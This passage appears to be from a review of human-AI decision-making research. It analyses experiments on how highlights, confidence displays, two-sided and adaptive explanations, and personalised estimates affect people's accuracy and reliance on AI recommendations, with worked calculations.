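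The comparison between LIME and attention is even harder to interpret. LIME was better by 5.1 points without a tutorial and by 6.7 points with one, but its highlights used two colours to show direction, while the attention highlights used only one. In Experiment 2, adding direction to the linear model's highlights added 12.9 points. Direction alone could therefore explain LIME's whole advantage, even if attention picked out equally useful words. A fair comparison would show the LIME words in a single colour too.

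### Whether the colours give away the answer

Part of the gain from signed highlights may come from readers guessing the AI's recommendation by counting the coloured words, which they can do without understanding how people write fake reviews.

Lai and colleagues instead see signed highlights as help that influences people relatively weakly and so preserves more of their agency than a stated recommendation. In Experiment 3, they left out the label partly so that BERT's higher accuracy would not affect people through its recommendations. If people can read the recommendation from the colours, signed highlights may not preserve more agency, and leaving out the label may not prevent the recommendations from influencing people.

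Counting colours would be enough to produce the accuracy they observed. Suppose that the majority colour always matches the AI's label, and that people adopt it for 40% of the reviews and judge the rest as well as the no-help group did:

0.4 × 86.3% + 0.6 × 60.4% = 70.8%

People with signed highlights averaged 70.7%. They could have achieved this by copying the AI on two reviews out of five and ignoring the colours on the other three. However, the majority colour will not always match the AI's label, because the AI adds up the weights of all the words, including those without a highlight, and three dark green words can outweigh seven pale red ones. People would then need to copy somewhat more often to reach that average.

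The effect of the printed label points the same way. For Lai and Tan's participants, who had no other help, the label was worth 10.8 points. Adding it to signed highlights was worth 1.6 points, and probably no more than about 5. Participants with signed highlights were still far less accurate than the AI, so its recommendation should have helped them considerably if it had been news to them. That it did not suggests that many had already inferred it. (They may also have had more confidence in their own judgment after the tutorial, and so paid less attention to the label.)

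Experiment 3 provides the best evidence against the idea that people merely copied the majority colour. BERT was right more often than the linear model, so people who copied should have done better with BERT's highlights, but participants did worse. Copying could still explain this if LIME's ten words often failed to reveal BERT's answer, or if people trusted those colours less. Neither is implausible, since fewer people found the BERT tutorials useful.

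The benefit of the tutorials is also ambiguous. A tutorial raised accuracy with the linear model's highlights from 64.1% to 72.8%. Counting red words takes no training, so participants may have learned patterns and used the colours to apply them. But the tutorial also included ten examples, and the AI happened to be right about all of them. Participants may instead have learned that the colours are reliable and copied them more often, without understanding the patterns any better.

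In Experiment 2, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. This too is compatible with both accounts. Someone who copies the colours for some reviews and judges the rest alone with 60% accuracy will agree with the AI more often when it is right, because their judgment is better than chance.

Revealing the label probably explains much of the gain from signed highlights, though perhaps not all. Experiment 2 had no group that took the tutorial and then saw only the label. If such a group also reached about 70%, the coloured words would have added little beyond the label. Another test would be to highlight five red and five green words in every review, so that counting them doesn't reveal the label. If people still did much better than with ten blue words, they would have to be learning something about the review from the individual words.

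The answer affects which display a designer should choose. A plain label takes less space than ten coloured words and makes the AI's influence obvious. Signed highlights are worth the extra reading only if people use them to judge the review or to notice when the AI's reasons are poor.

### Describing the AI's mistakes as well as the task

The guidelines are about reviews and don't describe where the AI tends to go wrong. The ten examples don't show this either, because the AI is right in all of them. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their tutorials failed to establish the proper level of trust in the AI, and they recommend teaching its strengths and weaknesses together.

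*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports user studies of behaviour descriptions, which tell people how well a model performs on a particular group of cases. Across three domains and 225 participants, the descriptions significantly improved team performance in some cases. People corrected more of the AI's failures and relied on it more where it was more accurate.

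An invented example from hotel reviews shows how both effects contribute. Suppose the AI is right 86.3% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time on very short reviews, which make up a tenth of the total. It must then be right on 90.3% of the others. A reader who is 60% accurate alone learns this, ignores the AI on short reviews and follows it on all the rest. Their accuracy is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90.3% = 87.3%

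This is 1 point better than the AI, so it counts as complementary performance. Most of the improvement over the 74.0% in Experiment 2 comes from following the AI on ordinary reviews. The rule for short reviews adds the final point only because the AI is less accurate than the reader on them. If the AI were right on 65% of short reviews, a reader who is right on 60% would lose accuracy by ignoring it, even though the description would correctly identify a weakness.

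Someone also has to find the groups of cases where the AI does badly and describe them clearly enough for people to recognise. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) proposes learning rules for human-AI teams and stating them in plain language. People learn these rules during onboarding, much as Lai's participants learned the guidelines before starting the task.

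Lai and colleagues had also suggested interactive explanations to reduce people's confusion about the highlighted words. Readers could ask how important any word in the review is, or add and remove words and see how the prediction changes. Someone puzzled by "chicago" could delete it and see whether the AI still classifies the review as deceptive.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, developed interfaces for interactive explanations and tested them in randomised experiments on three tasks. People found the AI's help more useful with these interfaces, but their performance improved little. Liu and colleagues warn that interaction may even reinforce people's biases. The student with the theory about the length of reviews, for example, might search the AI's reasons for those that support the theory and stop after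 finding one. Even a thorough search would show only how the AI responds to a word, not why deceptive writers use it.

An explanation can seem more useful to people than it is, and this matters for newer research too. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) asks people to compare explanations of fake-review detection, including highlighted words and explanations in ordinary language. The questionnaire covers, for example, which explanation was clearer, which increased trust more and which "helped me make a better decision". The answers are valuable for finding out what confuses people, but they don't measure whether an explanation improves decisions. In Experiment 1, 90% of those who took the combined tutorial also called it useful, and they were right on 59.2% of the reviews.

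The effect of highlights may also depend on what people already know. Lai and colleagues found no consistent differences by age, gender, education or experience writing reviews, but none of their participants detected fake reviews for a living. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compares experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student correctly, with an AI that offered either text highlights or a written explanation. The best of the study's fine-tuned models was correct up to 88% of the time.

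As with the hotel reviews, people were more accurate with the AI than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. The non-tutors followed its advice more consistently and became more accurate as a result, especially when it was right. The experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. They had their own rules about good praise, and an explanation that conflicts with those rules may look like an AI mistake even when the AI's answer is correct.

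## Explaining one answer or two

On the hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than people, so a display could raise their accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often. The same could happen on the eight tasks that Bansal and colleagues examined from earlier studies of explanations, which ranged from predicting loan defaults to a trivia quiz, because the AI alone did better than people working with it in every case.

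"Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?" tested whether explanations help people judge when to follow the AI, using tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. It compared a baseline that showed the AI's confidence with explanations that gave evidence for one answer (Explain-Top-1) or two (Explain-Top-2).

### An AI about as accurate as its users

Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. In preliminary tests, unaided people were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

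The researchers kept only reviews with a clear sentiment, because accuracy means little when the right answer is disputable. This choice favours people, since a careful reader can catch the AI's mistakes when a review is unambiguous.

The AI was RoBERTa, a neural language model, and LIME supplied the highlights for the reviews. Explain-Top-1 coloured the phrases that most supported the recommended answer, in the colour of that answer's button. Explain-Top-2 also coloured phrases that supported the other answer, in a different colour matched to that answer. Both displays showed the recommendation and the AI's confidence.

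One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the LSAT questions because no program available to them could write reasonable ones. The researcher shortened the preparation book's explanation of each right answer and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone. When the AI was wrong, people read an argument for its answer that a person had made as convincing as possible. The arguments were also unrelated to how RoBERTa chose its answer, so they could help people notice a weak answer but not a fault in the model's reasoning.

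Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, screened them with a few practice questions and randomly assigned them to displays, with about 100 people per condition. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they could judge the AI's reliability as they went.

The payments discouraged copying the AI. For reviews, participants earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus 50 cents for getting more than 90% right or a dollar for more than 95%. Someone who copied every recommendation would get 42 of 50 reviews right, four short of the smaller bonus. The incentive not to copy was weaker for the LSAT questions, where the bonuses started at 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy. Copying every recommendation there gave 13 right answers out of 20, enough for the middle bonus.

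### Little difference in overall accuracy

In a pilot experiment on beer reviews, neither explanation significantly changed accuracy compared with showing confidence alone. The pilot used a simple linear classifier and tested each display on 50 people. They did slightly better with Explain-Top-1 than with Explain-Top-2, and some found the highlights confusing because they did not seem to match what the AI did. For the main study, Bansal and colleagues predicted that Explain-Top-1 would lead to higher accuracy than Explain-Top-2 but only match showing confidence alone.

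In the main study, people working alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews, and the AI alone was right on 84%. People shown the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those shown Explain-Top-1 reached 88%. On all three tasks, people assisted by the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, whichever display they saw, but no explanation improved accuracy significantly over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

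| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| Relative gain from recommendation and confidence, compared with people alone | about 9% | 2.2% | 20.1% |
| Explain-Top-1 against Explain-Top-2 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.42 | p = 0.68 |
| Explain-Top-1 against the confidence baseline | p = 0.24 | p = 0.22 | p = 0.64 |

These results are stronger evidence against large benefits than against small ones. On beer reviews, the margin of error was about 1.5 points either way, so a gain of more than half a point is unlikely.

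On book reviews, the average was 1.23 standard errors higher with Explain-Top-1. If the standard error was about the same as for beer, the estimated gain is 1 point, with an interval from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 2.5. It is therefore quite possible that Explain-Top-1 helps by one point on book reviews, but not by five.

The LSAT results are less precise because each person answered only 20 questions. With 100 people per display, the margin of error is probably close to 3 points. It may be wider, because Bansal and colleagues report that 35% of 508 participants passed the screening, which is too few for 100 people per display.

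On beer reviews, the published test statistic implies that people were about 0.7 points more accurate when the AI explained one answer (Explain-Top-1) than when it explained two, with an interval from 0.9 points worse to 2.2 points better. A designer who cares only about overall accuracy on a task like this has little reason to prefer either.

### Opposite effects when the AI is right and wrong

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people shown Explain-Top-1 were more accurate than people shown the confidence baseline when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. Explain-Top-2 had a weaker effect in both cases. The pilot had shown the same pattern.

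One book review that the AI wrongly called positive shows how this can happen. It opens with its most positive sentence and ends negatively. With only the opening highlighted, a reader can easily stop there and miss the ending. Highlighting the most negative sentence as well draws attention to the reason for rejecting the AI's recommendation.

The second highlight can also mislead, because a program can find the most negative phrase in any review, even a glowing one. A reader who sees one complaint coloured as prominently as the praise may give it too much weight and reject a correct recommendation. In the LSAT task, the argument for the second answer was as polished as the argument for the first, whichever was right. With four options, both answers could also be wrong, and then Explain-Top-2 gave no argument for the correct one.

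A persuasive explanation is riskier on the LSAT questions than on the reviews, because the AI was right only 65% of the time on the LSAT questions. If the explanation raised people's accuracy by 2 points when the AI was right, a 3.7-point drop when it was wrong would cancel the gain. On the reviews, it would take a 10.5-point drop.

The small number of AI errors limits the evidence for this split. Everyone who judged a given set of reviews saw the same eight AI errors, and everyone who answered the LSAT questions saw the same seven. One misleading highlight could noticeably change the average for cases where the AI was wrong, and recruiting more participants would not show whether the pattern holds for other reviews.

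*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* nevertheless found a similar pattern in a later experiment. When people classified biographies, explanations that showed important features raised accuracy on cases the AI got right (p = 0.01). The gain for income predictions was close to significant (p = 0.06). On cases the AI got wrong, people with these explanations did worse than people with no AI. They saw both the explanation and the wrong recommendation, so this comparison cannot separate the harm done by each.

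### What people said they did with the display

After the task, Bansal and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI's information, and two researchers classified 409 of the responses. Most people used both the AI and their own judgment. Some started with the AI's answer and then read the text, while others, 25% of the total, made up their minds first and used the AI as a check.

People judging reviews more often started from the AI's answer, while people answering LSAT questions more often used it as a later check. The layout may explain this. In the review tasks, the words that were important to the AI's answer were highlighted in the text itself, so people could not read a review without seeing the highlights. In the LSAT task, the researchers put all the AI's information in a separate panel on the right to discourage blind copying. However, the LSAT questions were harder and took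 about a minute each, compared with 17 seconds for a review, so the layout may not be the only cause.

Explanations also changed how carefully some people read. Among participants who said they had used the explanations, 27% of those given beer reviews and 32% of those given book reviews said the highlights helped them read faster. One said they "skimmed [the AI's] highlighted words". Skimming saves time when the highlighted phrases are representative of the review, but a reader who skims could miss a negative ending that Explain-Top-1 left uncoloured.

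Across all three tasks, only about 5% of the people who saw an explanation said they used it to check the AI's reasoning, which is the usual purpose of explanations. One wrote that Marvin sometimes focused on the wrong points, which made them cautious about its advice. The question was open-ended, so others may have checked the reasoning without saying so. But if the true share is close to 5%, most people were not using the highlights to detect mistakes, which makes it less surprising that their accuracy did not improve when the AI was wrong.

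### Book reviews and overlapping errors

Book reviews were an exception to the pattern. When the AI was wrong about a book, people with Explain-Top-1 were 5% more accurate than those with the confidence baseline. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's errors on books were easy to recognise. After seeing these errors, participants may have learned to rely on the AI less, so that one-sided highlights no longer persuaded them.

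Participants' own accounts give this some support. On book reviews, 30% said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on LSAT questions. One person stopped taking the AI's advice after following it to two wrong answers. A beer-review participant began following every recommendation after getting several reviews wrong on their own.

But people with the confidence baseline saw the same recommendations and got the same feedback, so they had the same chance to learn that the AI made obvious mistakes. Lower trust can explain why Explain-Top-1 did no harm on book reviews, but not why people did better with it than without it. That improvement would require the highlights to make the mistakes easier to see, perhaps by showing that the AI had focused on an irrelevant phrase.

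The improvement may also be due to chance. With only eight errors per person, a comparison of two groups of 100 has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, as large as the improvement. If the 5% means percentage points, it amounts to 0.4 more correct answers per person and raises overall accuracy by 0.8 points.

The account does draw attention to something that overall accuracy leaves out, which is whether people and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose unaided people are right on 85% of the book reviews, as in the preliminary test. Let R be their accuracy on the reviews where the AI is right, and W their accuracy where it is wrong. Then

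0.84 × R + 0.16 × W = 0.85

If R is 83%, W must be about 96%, so people would catch nearly all the AI's errors. If R is 90%, W is only about 59%. People and the AI are about equally accurate in both cases, but the best accuracy they could reach together differs. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or their own judgment would be wrong only when both were wrong, so their accuracy would be 99.3% in the first case and 93.4% in the second.

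Bansal and colleagues found many beer reviews and LSAT questions that the AI got right and people found difficult, but fewer such book reviews. This explains why the AI's recommendations helped less with books. It also limits how easy the AI's errors on books can have been. If people rarely struggled where the AI was right, R was high, so the equation requires a lower W. The researchers also say that the AI's errors were more strongly correlated with people's on book reviews than on the other tasks. Both statements can be true if people were right on, say, 60% of the AI's errors. Most people would then have recognised most of the AI's mistakes, but their own errors would still have overlapped considerably with the AI's.

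Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights chosen by a person, and a display that explained either one answer or two depending on the AI's confidence. Guo and colleagues later used the data to estimate how much the explanations could have helped.

### Photographs from one species or from five

Explain-Top-2 had a weaker effect in both directions, which suggests that two-sided evidence makes people more sceptical of the AI in general. An experiment on bird photographs found the same trade-off on a larger scale. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 people without special training to judge whether an AI had named the right species. Each person judged 30 photographs, comparing each one with five labelled photographs. For 33 people, all five came from the species the AI had named. The other 27 saw one photograph from each of the five species the AI ranked as most probable.

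| | Five photographs of the named species | One photograph of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy in the experiment | 54.6% | 64.6% |

When people saw examples from only one species, they accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. Some species in the dataset look very alike, so a tern of the wrong species still resembles the bird in the photograph. Seeing the alternatives made people realize that another species might match better.

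Nguyen and colleagues conclude that examples from several species improve accuracy by nearly 10 points. However, they deliberately chose as many wrong labels as right ones, and the AI was right on 88.6% of the full set of test photographs. If people behaved in the same way at that accuracy, the result would reverse:

one species: 0.886 × 91.0% + 0.114 × 22.3% = 83.2%

five species: 0.886 × 79.8% + 0.114 × 49.3% = 76.3%

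The two displays lead to equally accurate decisions when the AI is right about 71% of the time. Showing five species is better only when the AI is right less often than that, because the errors people catch then outnumber the correct labels they reject. People might become less suspicious of an AI that is usually right, and so reject fewer of its correct labels.

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, can separate better judgment from greater scepticism. Let H be the share of right labels that people accept and F the share of wrong labels that they accept. The function Z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

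d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher d′ means people are better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and a higher c means they need more evidence before they accept a label. When calculated from the group averages, d′ rises from 0.58 with one species to 0.82 with five, and c rises from −1.05 to −0.43.

The comparison species therefore helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, but also made them much less willing to accept any label. When the AI is usually right, the second effect lowers accuracy more than the first raises it. If people had gained the better judgment without the extra scepticism, their accuracy at the AI's normal error rate would have been about 85%. That is higher than with either display, but still lower than if they had accepted every label.

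### Evidence without a recommendation

In all these displays, people knew which answer the AI preferred. Some researchers have proposed removing the recommendation and giving people evidence about every possible answer, so that they can test their own ideas. Le, Miller and colleagues tried this with house prices in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants saw six features of a house, such as its age and construction quality, and decided whether its price was low, medium or high.

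The explanations used a measure called weight of evidence. For an answer h and a feature x, it is

woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction quality but only 20% of other houses do. Excellent quality is then three times as common among high-priced houses, so its weight of evidence for a high price is log 3, or about 1.1. Each feature therefore has a separate value for each of the three price ranges. A negative value counts against that price range, and a two-sided display can include this evidence as well as the evidence in favor.

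One group saw the AI's recommendation with the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence but no recommendation. A third saw the evidence for all three price ranges, also without a recommendation. Le and colleagues found that the third group made better decisions than the other two. It was less prone to over-reliance than the group with the recommendation, but slightly more likely to reject the AI's answer when it was right.

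The comparison between the two groups without a recommendation is the most informative because it excludes the influence of the AI's stated answer. But those groups may have differed in more than the number of answers explained. The display for one answer could not name the price range its evidence supported, because that would have revealed the recommendation. People shown evidence for all three ranges could see what each piece meant, so part of their advantage may resemble the benefit of signed highlights over unsigned ones. Le and colleagues measured decisions with the Brier score, which takes people's stated certainty into account, so better scores do not necessarily mean more correct answers.

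Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found no such gain in a different task. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words, which included misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Overall performance, again measured by the Brier score, did not differ significantly between displays. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while people who saw only a recommendation averaged 28.9 seconds.

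The displays did change how much evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with c, where a lower value means that people say "yes" more readily:

| Display | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

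Adding an explanation to the recommendation made people even more willing to accept a theme, but adding a tool for exploring alternatives hardly changed the recommendation's effect. This resembles the difference between Explain-Top-1 and Explain-Top-2, although Benk and Miller do not report a direct comparison of these two displays. People who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but their threshold for accepting one was the same as other people's.

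Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because it changes which errors people make without changing their overall performance. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms and fewer missed themes. In the forensic work that inspired the task, more false alarms would mean more innocent suspects. But the participants' baseline value of c was 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say "yes". If themes are present half the time and both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best value is 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. Whether the shift does harm therefore depends on how bad false alarms are compared with misses.

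### Where the opposing evidence comes from

In Explain-Top-2, the arguments for both answers come from one model, which already predicts one of the two answers. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether the opposing argument has more influence when it comes from another model. They used only those Chicago hotel reviews on which two models disagreed. Every participant saw the same 20 reviews with the first model's recommendations, 12 of which were correct and 8 wrong.

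The 178 participants saw one of four displays: the recommendation alone, the recommendation with highlights supporting it, the recommendation with highlights for both answers, or the supporting highlights followed by the second model's prediction and its own highlights. Participants shown the second model over-relied significantly less than those shown only supporting highlights (p < 0.001). They also over-relied less than those shown one model's highlights for both answers (p = 0.009), so highlighting both answers cannot explain the whole effect.

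The second model's display included a sentence stating that another model predicted the opposite answer. People may have reacted to the disagreement and paid little attention to the highlighted words. A display with two conflicting predictions and no highlights would test this, but the experiment had none. One-sided highlights did not increase over-reliance compared with the recommendation alone, so the experiment did not reproduce the persuasive effect that Bansal and colleagues found on beer reviews.

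Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. Reingold and colleagues argue that it would have fallen if people had become more sceptical of everything the AI recommended. But if an AI is right 60% of the time, following both its right and wrong recommendations 10 points less often would reduce accuracy by only 2 points, compared with 7.4 points on the full set of reviews. With about 45 people per group, the margin of error is around 4.5 points, too wide to detect a 2-point fall.

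A designer can also choose the second answer by predicting the user's likely answer. The AI's second choice may be one that no person would consider, so arguing against it would teach the user little. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, built a separate model of human choices for a task in which people recommended exercises. Their explanation compared the AI's choice with the answer an average person would probably give, and covered only where the two differed. The usual one-sided explanation listed all the reasons for the AI's choice.

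In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw the comparison improved their own skill at the task significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations, and the two groups' decisions with the AI were about equally accurate. People also learned more when the comparison used the predicted human answer than when it used a random one, but this difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their actual answer first and comparing the AI's choice with that did not significantly change accuracy or learning, but it left them feeling less competent and less in control. Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, so the improvement may not last.

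## Changing the explanation with the AI's confidence or the user's needs

On beer reviews, Explain-Top-1 gave the best results when the AI was right, but Explain-Top-2 did less damage when it was wrong. To try to combine these advantages, Bansal and colleagues switched between the two displays based on the AI's confidence, since errors are more common when confidence is low. They modeled this on an efficient assistant who raises doubts and alternatives only when there is a reason to.

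### Switching at the median confidence

The researchers first had to correct RoBERTa's confidence scores. They used isotonic regression, which sorts cases with known answers by the model's raw score and replaces each score with the share of right answers among cases with similar scores. It merges neighbouring groups where needed so that a higher raw score never becomes a lower confidence. For example, if the model was right on 93% of the cases it scored at about 0.99, the display would show 93%.

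They set the threshold between confident and unsure at the AI's median confidence on the 50 reviews, which was 89.2% for beer and 88.9% for books, so that 25 reviews fell on each side. Above the threshold, the display highlighted only phrases that supported the recommended answer. Below it, the display also highlighted phrases for the other answer.

The AI's record in the two halves was the same for beer and books:

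| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold (one answer explained) | 24 | 1 |
| Below the threshold (two answers explained) | 18 | 7 |

The AI's confidence was a good guide to its errors, since 7 of the 8 were in the lower-confidence half of the reviews. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in that half, where the display added a second set of highlights supporting the other answer. If those highlights made people 5 percentage points less likely to accept any recommendation in that half, people would on average gain 0.35 correct answers by rejecting wrong recommendations and lose 0.9 by rejecting right ones. Their accuracy over all 50 reviews would fall by 1.1 percentage points. To avoid lowering accuracy, the highlights would have to raise the rejection rate for wrong recommendations at least 2.6 times as much as the rate for right ones.

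For the LSAT questions, the display switched between one written argument and two. It also showed a percentage, calculated by scaling the probabilities of the AI's two most probable answers to add up to 100%. If the AI gave the four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, people would see 62.5% for its first choice, which overstates its chance of being right.

### Lower agreement, but no better accuracy

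Bansal and colleagues predicted that adaptive explanations would improve team accuracy, but they found no significant improvement over the confidence baseline on beer reviews (p = 0.31), book reviews (p = 0.28) or LSAT questions (p = 0.87). The test statistics correspond to a loss of 0.8 points on beer reviews and a gain of 0.8 points on book reviews, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. These estimates assume that accuracy varied between people about as much as it did with Explain-Top-1 on beer reviews.

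As intended, when the AI was unsure, people shown adaptive explanations agreed with it less often than people shown Explain-Top-1 did, on all three tasks. On beer reviews, adaptive explanations led to better decisions than Explain-Top-1 when the AI was wrong, and than Explain-Top-2 when it was right. These differences were smaller on the other tasks, and Bansal and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

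They give two possible reasons why accuracy did not rise. One is that an AI is sometimes confident and wrong, and showing only supporting evidence in those cases does not help people notice the error. The other is that a person who distrusts a recommendation still has to solve the problem, and the second set of highlights may not make that easier.

For the reviews, the second reason must matter more. Each set contained only one confident error, so missing it could lower accuracy by only 2 percentage points. In the less confident half, accuracy depended on telling seven errors from 18 correct recommendations. The second reason is also stronger for LSAT questions, which offer four answers instead of two.

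Another possible reason is that people with the confidence baseline could already apply the same rule themselves. Of the 90 people who mentioned using the AI's confidence, 27% described a cutoff below which they were likely to distrust it. One accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above 85%. The cutoffs averaged 83% for beer reviews and 89% for book reviews, close to the thresholds that Bansal and colleagues had chosen. People were about as likely to mention using confidence whether or not they also saw an explanation. For these users, the switch from one set of highlights to two repeated what they already knew from the percentage.

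### Highlights chosen by a person

In the pilot, some people had found the highlights confusing, so poor highlights might have hidden the benefit of switching. To test this, one researcher read each review and marked a short, convincing passage for each answer. Another group saw these passages instead of LIME's phrases, with the same thresholds. Bansal and colleagues meant the hand-marked passages as an upper bound on the quality an automatic method could reach.

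Accuracy with the hand-picked passages did not differ significantly from accuracy with LIME's highlights on beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). But people liked them more. The table shows the share who said that the AI's assistance had helped them:

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence only | 57% | 49% | 45% |
| Adaptive explanations by a person | 70% | 65% | 63% |

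When asked specifically about the explanations, 53% of people found the hand-picked ones useful on beer reviews, and 38% found LIME's useful. On book reviews, the figures were 50% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues had not planned these comparisons and claim no statistical significance for them. With about 100 people per group, the margin of error on each difference is around 13 points. But the difference in the table has the same direction on all three tasks, so the preference is probably real.

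When a person picks the most convincing passage for each answer, the reader has to weigh a good passage for the right answer against a good passage for the wrong one. Two good passages are more pleasant to read than two puzzling ones, but no more informative about which answer is right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations should aim to inform people, helping them quickly see when the AI's reasoning is sound and when to be suspicious of it. An explanation chosen to convince will look much the same whether or not the reasoning is sound.

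### What perfect use of the rule would achieve

Suppose that people had used the adaptive display on beer reviews exactly as the designers intended. They would follow the AI on every review above the threshold and get 24 out of 25 right. Below the threshold they would ignore its recommendation and decide for themselves. Unaided people were right on 82% of the beer reviews, so they would get

0.82 × 25 = 20.5

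right in that half. Their total would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89%.

People who saw only the recommendation and the confidence already averaged 89%, so even following the rule every time would not have improved on the baseline.

The calculation assumes that unaided people are equally accurate in both halves. If the reviews on which the AI has low confidence are also harder for people, and people get only 75% of them right, overall accuracy falls to 85.5%. If people find those reviews easier and get 90% right, it rises to 93%. Bansal and colleagues published no separate figures for the two halves.

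The 89% limit applies to only one way of using the display. Someone who reads both sets of highlights might judge the doubtful reviews better than an unaided person, but the improvement would have to be large to reach 94% overall. A person who follows the AI in the upper half would need 23 correct answers out of 25 in the lower half, or 92%, which is 10 points above unaided accuracy.

There may have been slightly more room for improvement on book reviews. If unaided people were 85% accurate, as in the preliminary test, the same strategy would give 90.5% accuracy. The confidence baseline raised accuracy by 2.2% of its unaided value, which would put it at about 87%. Participants could then have gained 3.5 points by using the display as intended, but the display's estimated benefit was less than a point.

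### Estimating the person's own chance of being right

A threshold at the AI's median confidence doesn't account for the user's accuracy. If a person is right on 82% of beer reviews and the AI reports a calibrated confidence of 85%, the AI is more likely to be right unless something in the review favours the person. Yet the adaptive display would give reasons against the AI's answer, because 85% is below the median. Similarly, if the AI is 65% sure and the person has a 55% chance of being right, encouraging the person to doubt the AI makes a mistake more likely.

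*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) compared the AI's confidence with an estimate of each participant's chance of being right on the same case. Participants used five facts about a person, such as their job, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

To make the estimate, the researchers first had each participant judge 20 people without help. A program then fitted a decision tree to the answers and turned it into a short list of rules that the participant seemed to follow. Participants could edit any rules that did not match their thinking. For each new case, the program found similar people in the data whose income was known and applied the participant's rules to them. The estimate was the share of these people that the rules got right, with closer matches counting for more. If the rules were right about eight of ten equally similar people, the program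 would put the participant's chance of being right at 80%.

Ma and colleagues tested three displays based on the comparison, each on a separate group. The first showed the person's and the AI's chances of being right side by side, with a sentence stating whose was higher. The second asked for the person's own answer before revealing the AI's recommendation, but only when the person's chance was higher. The third always showed LIME's explanation but hid the recommendation when the person's chance was higher. The experiment also included a group without AI help and a confidence baseline, and 289 people gave valid responses. The AI was right 70% of the time.

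| Display | Accuracy | Compared with the confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | – |
| Recommendation and confidence | 72.0% | – |
| Both chances shown | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| Person answers first if more likely to be right | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
| Recommendation hidden if the person is more likely to be right | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

All three personalised displays did better on average than people alone, the AI alone and the confidence baseline. Only the display that sometimes asked for the person's answer first was significantly better than the baseline, by 4.7 points (95% interval from about 1 to 8 points, before correction for multiple comparisons).

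The benefit came from cases where the AI was wrong. With each personalised display, people accepted wrong recommendations less often than with the confidence baseline, although the difference was only marginally significant when both chances were shown. They accepted right ones about as often. The displays also helped when the AI was wrong despite a confidence above 70%, a problem that a rule based only on confidence cannot solve. In these cases, people did significantly better when both chances were shown (p = 0.005) and when the display could ask for their answer first (p = 0.022). A confident AI can still be less reliable than a particular person on a particular case, and these displays showed the person this or made them think for themselves.

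The confidence baseline in this experiment was easy to beat because it did no better than no help, although it had added 7 points on beer reviews. Ma and colleagues also had no group that always answered before seeing the recommendation, or that always saw an explanation without a recommendation. Their experiment therefore shows that one personalised display beat one fixed display, but a simpler fixed display might have done as well as the personalised one. Estimating people's ability would be worthwhile only if it improved on what such a display could achieve.

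However, when the AI was right but its confidence was below 70%, people whose display sometimes hid the recommendation did worse than those in the confidence baseline (p = 0.032). Ma and colleagues think these participants had got used to working alone and became too sceptical. When the display stated both chances, 23% of participants doubted the estimate of their ability and 25% ignored it. One said the AI "did not actually know about me".

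The method also needs 20 practice decisions and a set of rules from every user, which is feasible when each case consists of five facts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not suit text or images. A reader of hotel reviews, for example, would find it hard to write down how they recognise a fake.

### Letting an algorithm choose the display

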